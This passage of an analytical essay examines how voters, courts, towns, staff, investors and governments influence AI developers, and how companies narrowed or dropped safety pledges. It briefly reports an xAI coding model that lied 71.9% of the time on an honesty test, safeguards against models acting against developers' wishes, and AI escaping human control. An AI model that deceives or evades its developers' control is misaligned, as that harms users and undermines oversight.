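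Outsiders whose threats become rare but stay serious have reason to insist on lock-in, but those whose threats become feeble can't get it. In the invented economy from earlier, with *q* at 0.3, temporary payments could not prevent a revolt if 40% of the economy would survive it. If only 30% would survive, revolt is worth about 1.13 to each poor person instead of 1.5, and the elite can prevent it with a tax of about 17% during threats and none between them. If less than about 27% would survive, revolt is worth less than doing nothing, and the elite need not pay anything.

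Comparing similar events at different times can help distinguish a loss of capacity from a low *q*. If a serious AI incident in 2029 angers the public as much as one in 2026 did, but developers make much smaller concessions, capacity has probably fallen. If developers still make concessions after incidents but withdraw them once public attention fades, the problem is a low *q*.

### Why people might lose leverage for good

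Acemoglu and Robinson argued that European elites shared wealth and power to avoid unrest, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that AI could weaken this incentive to share. If AI and robots can do the work, strikes will no longer halt production. AI can also help a government watch and suppress its opponents. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases quell it.

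Elites would then have a reason to unwind public education, healthcare, pensions and unemployment insurance, and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. Carvalho doubts that conscience would stop them. Wealthy families might use robots to make most of what they need and have little contact with anyone else. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. The elite he describes is much broader than the AI industry. If powerful AI turns out to be cheap to build anywhere, he expects the leading developers to lose much of their power, but owners of capital would still need workers less.

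People could lose influence even if no elite tries to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deliberate ways of steering institutions, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence people have because institutions depend on them. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, can be less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and elections might then continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

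One reason for doubt is that pensioners do well in many democracies because they vote, even though they have no labour to withhold. But their votes count only because officials, police and soldiers respect the results, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace many of these people too. Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who still have leverage may use it to interrupt that progress, for instance by refusing to host data centres.

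Both arguments predict what will happen once AI can do most work. They don't show that the decline has begun.

### When dependence gives leverage

A developer may depend heavily on outsiders and still be able to ignore any one of them. Mohseni (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, but in a model where humanity bargains over resources with AI systems, not companies. The model is about whether people end up better off than they were before AI.

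Let θ (theta) be the share of its output that the AI could still produce without people. It then loses 1 − θ if they stop cooperating. Let γ (gamma) be the extra damage that people could do if bargaining failed, as a share of the AI's full output. Let *x*ₕ be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before. If the AI does not care about people, they can reach that level only when

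*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need 30% of an AI's output. If the AI would lose half its output without them, it is better off giving them that share than doing without them. If it would lose only a fifth, they must also be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output. That becomes harder as the AI grows more productive, because 10 units of damage is a tenth of an output of 100 but only a hundredth of 1,000. Similarly, a fixed fine matters less to a company as it grows, whereas a fine set as a percentage of revenue rises with revenue.

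The condition treats humanity as one bargainer. Mohseni then supposes that several identical groups can supply what the AI needs. Each group ends up no better off than it would have been without an agreement, however much the AI depends on the input. Leverage therefore requires a chokepoint, an input that the buyer can't replace and that someone can withhold.

A town has less leverage over an AI developer when other towns could host the same data centre. In an invented example, a data centre is worth 100 to the developer and costs a town 10 to host. If only one town has the land and power, it can demand up to 100, in money or safety conditions. If three towns are equally suitable, they undercut one another until the winner gets 10, which only covers its cost. The towns can recover their leverage by bargaining together, as Mohseni notes of suppliers who jointly control an input.

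Mohseni allows that AI may remain a tool. In that case, the other party is the people who control it, and the outcome depends partly on how much they care about everyone else. The reasoning about substitutes should therefore also apply to groups that provide something a developer needs, such as staff, investors, customers and host towns. It applies poorly to voters, courts and regulators, whose power comes from imposing penalties. Mohseni leaves such penalties out of the chokepoint result, and a developer cannot avoid a court's judgment by switching to a more lenient court.

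Real suppliers are also in a stronger position than the model's suppliers in some ways. Engineers and towns differ, and some will refuse any offer. Several developers also compete for their help. Mohseni finds that competition between AIs raises what people receive, though never above the value of their help.

A chokepoint may protect only those who control it. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite controls computing and its supply chain, while everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. The elite stays better off than before AI until AI hardly needs people, but the rest of the population has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. By the same reasoning, a government's control over chips helps the public only as far as the public can influence the government.

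### Voters and legislators

Majorities in both US parties think AI is developing too quickly. In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll, presented in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

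It is less clear whether public concern about AI is growing than how high it is now. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If this gap keeps growing, AI safety could become one party's cause, and developers would have less to fear whenever the other party governed.

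These worries also decided few votes in November. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quoted the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1%. But his respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on.

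Voters also need an acceptable alternative before they can credibly threaten to vote for someone else. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The industry has also been spending money on both parties. Mills noted that one political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Its backers include Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's model of captured democracy, in which a small group buys back the influence that voters gain.

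Voters therefore seem to be underusing their leverage more than losing it. They can still remove legislators, and one frightening incident could move AI up their list of priorities. Their leverage would look weaker if legislators kept rejecting widely popular safety rules, even after such incidents, without losing seats.

### Courts

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

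Fading public attention is less of a threat to a lawsuit than to a campaign for a new law. States already have the power to sue, and a case can continue for years after news coverage ends. Attention still matters at the start, because most state attorneys general are elected and choose which cases to bring.

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, which makes them a poor defence against a catastrophe. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the event Mills covered, thought existing liability law could address some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Fear of being sued over a chatbot's advice to teenagers gives a company little reason to test whether its model could help make a biological weapon.

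Legal pressure on developers is rising, but how much it can achieve won't be clear until cases end in judgments or settlements. A federal law that blocked state claims would do lasting damage to that pressure, as would a series of penalties too small to matter to a developer.

### Communities that host data centres

Towns have recently done more to obstruct the industry than voters have at the national level. On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The total of 40 slightly overstates voters' power, because nine of the results were non-binding and four concerned separate plots of land in one Ohio city.

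Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and a delayed project may still go ahead.

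Mohseni's result suggests why these victories may not change how developers behave. A company that one town turns away can try another, and Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser at the same event as Persily, pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment. A statewide ban removes many alternatives at once. Early in 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. If enough towns refuse, they can have some of the effect of a coalition even without an agreement.

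Most of these communities object to electricity bills, water use and the data centers themselves. Their refusal would affect safety testing only if somebody turned it into a demand for testing, and a town that would settle for cheaper power might then drop out. A town has the most leverage before construction. Once the data center is running, the developer has what it needed, and the town may depend on the tax revenue.

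Local leverage over AI developers is growing, but it may be temporary. It would shrink if states took planning decisions away from towns, or if developers could move projects with little delay or had already built most of the capacity they wanted.

### Staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. This remains the clearest demonstration of staff power at an AI developer. The threat worked because nearly everyone acted together and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The staff used their power to defeat an oversight body, so pressure from employees does not always support safety commitments. It can also help create them, as when protests at Google in 2018 led to a pledge on weapons that the company later dropped.

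AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, which could weaken or strengthen their staff's leverage. A company that needs fewer programmers can more easily replace those who resign. But an engineer who directs many AI agents may be responsible for far more work than before, so the company would lose more if that person left. The share of code that AI writes does not show which effect is larger. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is weak evidence that AI has reduced staff leverage, since companies could dismiss people before AI could program.

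Better evidence would come from what happens after people leave. If whole research teams resigned and a developer kept releasing models on schedule, staff would have lost much of the power they get from withholding work. Falling pay offers for experienced researchers, while the industry was still expanding, would also suggest this. If rivals kept competing fiercely for a few hundred people, those people would still have that power, even if most of their colleagues did not.

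Employees also have leverage because they know what happens inside the company. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may be able to notice when somebody skips a test, so staff could lose this leverage even if their pay held up. Employee pressure seems the most likely of all the channels to weaken early and stay weak, because developers are automating their own work first. This is an inference from how the technology is developing, and the effect on bargaining power is still uncertain.

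### Customers and investors

Losing one customer has almost no effect on a developer with millions of others. A large business has more influence, and competition between developers means it can switch to another. Carvalho describes how a large business could lose this influence. Once it has cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around AI, switching to an inferior model would put it at a disadvantage against its competitors. If the leading developers acted together, they could raise prices and the business would have to pay. It would be no better able to insist on safety conditions.

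If AI reduces wages, households will have less to spend, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken boycotts. For now, customers' leverage depends mainly on how easily they can switch suppliers. It helps to have good models available from many suppliers, including models that businesses can run themselves. Long exclusive contracts and rising switching costs would be signs that customers' leverage is shrinking.

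Investors can do more damage to developers because building data centres takes large sums of money. But investors usually want growth, so their pressure may work against safety unless an accident or a lawsuit threatens their returns. They can also undercut one another in the way Mohseni describes, since a fund that demands strict safeguards may lose the deal to one that doesn't. A developer that could pay for its next generation of models from its own profits would escape much of this pressure.

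### Governments

Governments come closest to controlling the chokepoints in AI development. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the chips that leading developers use. A government can also refuse permits, cancel contracts or close its market. Governments keep these powers even when few people protest, but whether they use them depends on what they want.

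Public pressure and official policy already diverge. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The franchise-extension model does not easily explain why an elite would ask for limits on itself, unless that elite mainly wants to restrict its rivals.

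Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that very capable AI could give a state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, but could also weaken its authority over private groups equipped with the same technology. A stronger state might control developers more easily but care less about its citizens. Carvalho expects security concerns to turn the leading developers into partners of the state, which would then need the companies it was supposed to restrain.

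Governments probably have more leverage over developers than any other group, and that leverage does not appear to be shrinking yet. It would be a warning sign if a government could not cancel a developer's contract without disabling its own defences, or could not examine a model without the developer's help. A government could also keep its power to stop developers while citizens lost influence over how it used that power. Developers would then have less to fear from the public.

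## Company safety pledges: what was promised and what was later weakened

AI developers wrote most of the limits they now accept on dangerous AI. The main pledges date from 2018 to 2024, and companies have since removed, narrowed or failed to meet several of them. Most of the formal retreats came after January 2025, when the US government turned against AI regulation. That timing fits the idea that promises lapse as outside pressure weakens, but rivals were also catching up and models were becoming more dangerous over the same period, which could also explain the retreats.

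### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Employees found out early the next year. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, published a list of uses of AI that the company would not pursue. The list included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

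On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI uses it had pledged not to pursue. Nobody outside the company had any say over the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited the "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. In its revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer rules out weapons.

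Google's staff had become less able to resist. The company had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after a protest against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Demand for military AI had grown as well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also went from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026, which weaker protest at Google can't explain.

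### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test major new models, to report what the models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also announced that President Joe Biden was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation, so the companies knew that binding rules might follow.

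In the full text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies stated that they intended to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text has no expiry date and no procedure for amendment or withdrawal, so the commitments formally last indefinitely if no such regulations arrive. But in Lyon and Maxwell's model, an industry does just enough to prevent a law, so companies have the least incentive to keep their promises when nobody expects one.

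By 2024, 16 companies had signed the voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 indicators, using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

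A company that scored zero there had published no evidence of security, but it may still have had security measures, since firms have good reason to keep some of them secret. The scores show how little an outsider could verify, but they come from a single period, so they can't show whether companies became less careful after the politics changed.

In March 2025, after Biden had left office, the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies, noticed that Anthropic's website no longer listed the voluntary commitments the company had made under his administration. When TechCrunch reported the removal, Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how it met them. A little publicity was enough to get this reaffirmation, but making it took Anthropic almost no effort.

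### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Also in July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Because the pledge was based on computing power OpenAI had already secured, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company secured more. If the total grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of it.

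In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Fading pressure does not explain this case well. In May 2024, Biden's executive order was in force and California's legislature was considering a strict AI safety bill. But no outsider could see how OpenAI allocated its chips, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people left the company and talked about it. A promise that outsiders cannot check may fail even when outside pressure is strong.

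### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The California Senate passed an AI safety bill on the day the companies signed, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

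Each company set its own thresholds and could revise its own framework. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, recounted in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI met the February deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders and published a fuller version six months late. In that version, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

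Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) also signed the Seoul commitments. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full safety framework. The commitments carried no penalty for missing a deadline or reading a threshold narrowly, so none of these companies had to renounce them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, while the White House was preparing its order and Britain was about to host an AI summit. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's interest in such policies and emphasised that it was adopting its own "unilaterally".

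Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks. The only exception it described was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the policy, but did not need its consent.

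The pause commitment remained in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, as GovAI noted, but the requirements around it changed. The table draws on the change logs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in the policy as it stood in July 2026.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added | Its stated reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and fewer fixed testing rules | A threshold for models that speed up AI research | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests |
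| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promised to define tests for the next danger level before reaching the current one | A threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | None | The dangers at that level did not call for such protection |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral pause commitment | Public safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review | One company's pause might not make the world safer |
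| 3.1 to 3.3, April to May 2026 | Little | A statement that it may pause anyway, and powers for the trust over outside review | Not applicable |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance | A duty to disclose when it has redacted a public report | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

Anthropic made both of its 2025 changes within two months of first activating ASL-3, the tier of safeguards meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In the post on version 3.0, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. Each time, it relaxed a requirement shortly before the requirement would have become burdensome, or at least before it expected that to happen. Such revisions may be sensible, because a company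 learns most about a rule when it prepares to follow it, but they are also what one would expect from a company avoiding a burden.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Of the industry-wide safeguards, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead and no competitor is about to catch up. It also promises to delay them if there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match them.

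Those conditions leave a large gap. If Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless, neither promise applies, because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This is also the situation in which a safety pledge would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

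### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after its board tried to remove Sam Altman. The framework rated each model's danger from low to critical, before and after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI promised to release a model only if its danger, once safeguards were in place, was no higher than medium, and to stop developing any model still rated critical after safeguards. OpenAI's leaders made these decisions, but the board could reverse them.

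OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced an earlier version in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before a model with "High" capabilities is released. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them. A board committee oversees the leaders.

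OpenAI made at least one of its safety rules stricter. In 2023, a model counted as a critical cybersecurity risk if it could find and exploit serious flaws across all software projects without human help. In 2025, OpenAI lowered the threshold to doing so in many well-defended critical systems, which a model would achieve sooner. But OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it formally tracks, a change that Fortune (2025) described as making tests for disinformation voluntary.

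The most disputed addition covered what OpenAI might do if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than a right to match the least careful competitor. But OpenAI judges whether they are met, so it can still loosen its promise in response to a rival without any outsider's agreement.

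OpenAI's reading of its own rules came into question in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. As Gallagher explained, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to test. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter before release.

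Google DeepMind made its framework conditional too. On the same day in 2025 that Google deleted the weapons list, it added a statement to the framework that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. A year later, Google upgraded Deep Think, a Gemini 3 reasoning mode. The upgraded version scored more than twice as high as the earlier Gemini 3 Pro on a difficult reasoning test. When Gallagher's group asked for new risk tests, Google pointed to its tests of the earlier model, then added that it had done further ones. A week after the upgrade, Google published documentation for a new model. Gallagher inferred that users had been using this model since the upgrade, which would mean Google applied its framework late.

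Companies have begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document showing how it meets new laws in California and Europe, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what those laws require (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had already made a similar division. The more ambitious promises tend to stay in the voluntary document, which the company can rewrite.

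### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts assigned grades against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged them. In the table of results, "existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
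|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Reviewers found that the four highest-graded companies had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore its pause commitment and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

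The overall grades are a poor guide to which companies broke their pledges. Anthropic dropped its best-known pledge between the two editions and kept its C+, because the index also covers research, openness and testing. Grades can also fall for reasons unrelated to broken promises. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and several reviewers were already prominent critics of the industry. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

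### How the retreats line up with outside pressure

| Pledge | Pressure when companies made it | What happened later | Pressure at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons ban, June 2018 | Staff petition and resignations | Google deleted it in February 2025 | Weaker staff protest and growing military demand |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Federal order and legislation in prospect | Patchy public evidence of compliance by 2025 | Trump had revoked the order |
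| OpenAI's computing promise, July 2023 | The same, though OpenAI made it on its own initiative | Reportedly unmet by May 2024 | Federal order in force, strict state bill under debate |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, September 2023 | Federal order in preparation, British summit approaching | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | Little prospect of a federal safety law, but a new California law in force |
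| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Federal order in force, recent boardroom crisis | OpenAI added the clause on rivals in April 2025 | Federal order gone |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Two governments as hosts, strict state bill advancing | xAI missed the deadline for a full framework in February 2025 | Federal order gone, state bill vetoed |

Apart from OpenAI's computing promise, the retreats with clear dates came after the threat of federal regulation had receded. Polls suggest that public concern was steady or rising at the time. If pressure explains the retreats, the pressure that mattered was the prospect of a law, which public concern alone did not create.

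However, timing alone can't distinguish that explanation from the others. On 20 January 2025, Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and intensified fears of Chinese competition. A weaker threat of regulation and a stronger rival would explain any retreat in the following months equally well.

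### Competition

In February 2026, Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for changing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they acted together. It also conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

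Anthropic had never had to pause under the policy, so it was acting on an expectation that it would lose its position if it did. The developer in the first section's example similarly breaks its promise as soon as it expects outsiders to lose their power. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. In a passage Gallagher quotes, they argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept the lost profits.

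Competition and fading leverage can also be parts of one explanation. In an invented example, a cautious developer values the safety gained from a pause at 30 units. By pausing, it loses 10 units if a law makes its rivals pause too, and 40 if they carry on. When such a law has a 60% chance of passing, the expected loss is 22 units, so the developer keeps its pledge. When the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss rises to 37 and the developer gives up the pledge.

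A developer that never feared the law could still retreat from a safety pledge because outsiders had lost leverage over its rivals. It would truthfully name competition as its reason. Anthropic cited both the political climate and the difficulty of acting alone in explaining its own retreat.

Competition explains OpenAI's clause on rivals and Google DeepMind's appeal to other organisations better than it explains broken promises that would have been easy to keep. xAI, for example, didn't finish its framework on time, though doing so would hardly have slowed it down. Competition also doesn't explain why a company should keep the power to decide when its rivals have become dangerous enough to release it from a promise.

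### Changed beliefs

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the original idea of such policies and later led Anthropic's rewrite, gives a different account. He wrote that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 because he had come to think the old design was flawed. In his view, ambitious but achievable goals had led Anthropic to build much better defences against people trying to trick its models into helping with weapons. But the next level required protection against the best-equipped state hackers, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without a pause that might last years.

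He also thought the pause rule distorted judgement. Gallagher quotes him as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise would oblige Anthropic to stop. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but a company that must stop when it finds danger may look less hard for it.

Karnofsky denied that the rewrite was a response to a recent loss of hope for regulation, which he thought had happened earlier. A unilateral pause had never been a core goal for him, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for leading people to think it was. That impression was natural given how the company had described its policy to the British government.

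Karnofsky's account helps explain why Anthropic took on new duties when it dropped the old one, including public risk reports every three to six months. Fading pressure alone does not explain this, because a company interested only in cutting costs had little reason to add them. Karnofsky also described a long and difficult process, which suggests that staff and reputational concerns gave the policy some protection, even though the board could legally change it at any time.

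Still, the change in belief came when the pledge was about to require a sacrifice. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People can revise their views honestly and still be quicker to accept arguments that benefit them. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest change of mind from a convenient one unless the company also changes its mind in ways that go against its own interests.

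### Government pressure to loosen limits

Governments can push developers to abandon restrictions as well as to adopt them. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree.

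Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

The Pentagon dispute is unlikely to have been the reason Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, although the two happened at about the same time. Karnofsky had already been working on the rewrite for a year, and the Pentagon was objecting to limits on how it could use Claude, which are separate from promises to pause. The dispute may have affected when Anthropic published the new policy or how people received it.

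Government demand is a better explanation for the companies' return to military work. Defence ministries offer money and influence, and a company that refuses them may lose both to a competitor. In a case such as Google's, staff had pressed for the pledge, but a government customer was now pressing against it. A developer can therefore come under more pressure overall but less pressure to keep a safety promise.

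### Pledges that companies kept

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the clearest case of a developer accepting a serious loss to keep a restriction. It had far more to fear from the federal government if it held out than if it gave way. Customers and staff might have punished it for yielding, so the refusal doesn't prove that the company was indifferent to pressure. But if developers always gave up whatever the strongest outsider wanted, Anthropic would have yielded.

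Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its newest model fell below the threshold for them, though it had not established that the model was above it. The filters sometimes block legitimate users, and several teams had to change their work to accommodate them, a burden Anthropic described as reasonable. Federal pressure was weak at the time, so something else led the company to keep its promise, perhaps its staff's convictions or the embarrassment of breaking such a specific commitment. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later, when it treated ChatGPT's new agent as High risk for biology without proof that it was.

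Google also honoured its weapons pledge at some cost, letting the Maven contract lapse and keeping the formal ban for more than six years. These cases suggest that companies tend to keep promises that are specific and cost little. A promise to stop building better models costs far more, and no developer covered here has kept one under its original terms when the time came to act on it.

### Proposed limits on capability

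Pressure rose again in the autumn of 2026, after a run of AI safety failures and the White House accord. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

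One suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. A shared numerical threshold has an advantage over a promise to be careful, because outsiders can tell when a company has crossed it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A developer might then stay within the limit while its models became much better at tasks such as breaking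 into computer networks.

The proposal fits the theory that developers offer more when outsiders have leverage. It also fits Anthropic's claim that it wants restraint as long as everyone is bound by it. The failures that alarmed the public may have alarmed the companies as well. Because there are only a handful of developers and many things changed at once, the history of these pledges can show that companies rewrite burdensome promises when they are free to, but not how much of any one retreat came from outsiders losing leverage.

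A limit that every leading developer accepted and outsiders could check would better test whether competition or weaker outside pressure caused the earlier retreats. No developer could then justify a retreat by saying its rivals were unconstrained. Suppose public and political pressure eased while the models remained no less dangerous and the evidence about safeguards stayed the same. If developers still kept to the limit, there would be good reason to think that competition had caused most of the earlier retreats. If they began to loosen it together, weaker pressure would be the more likely cause.

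## Government commitments on AI: orders, institutes, accords and delayed laws

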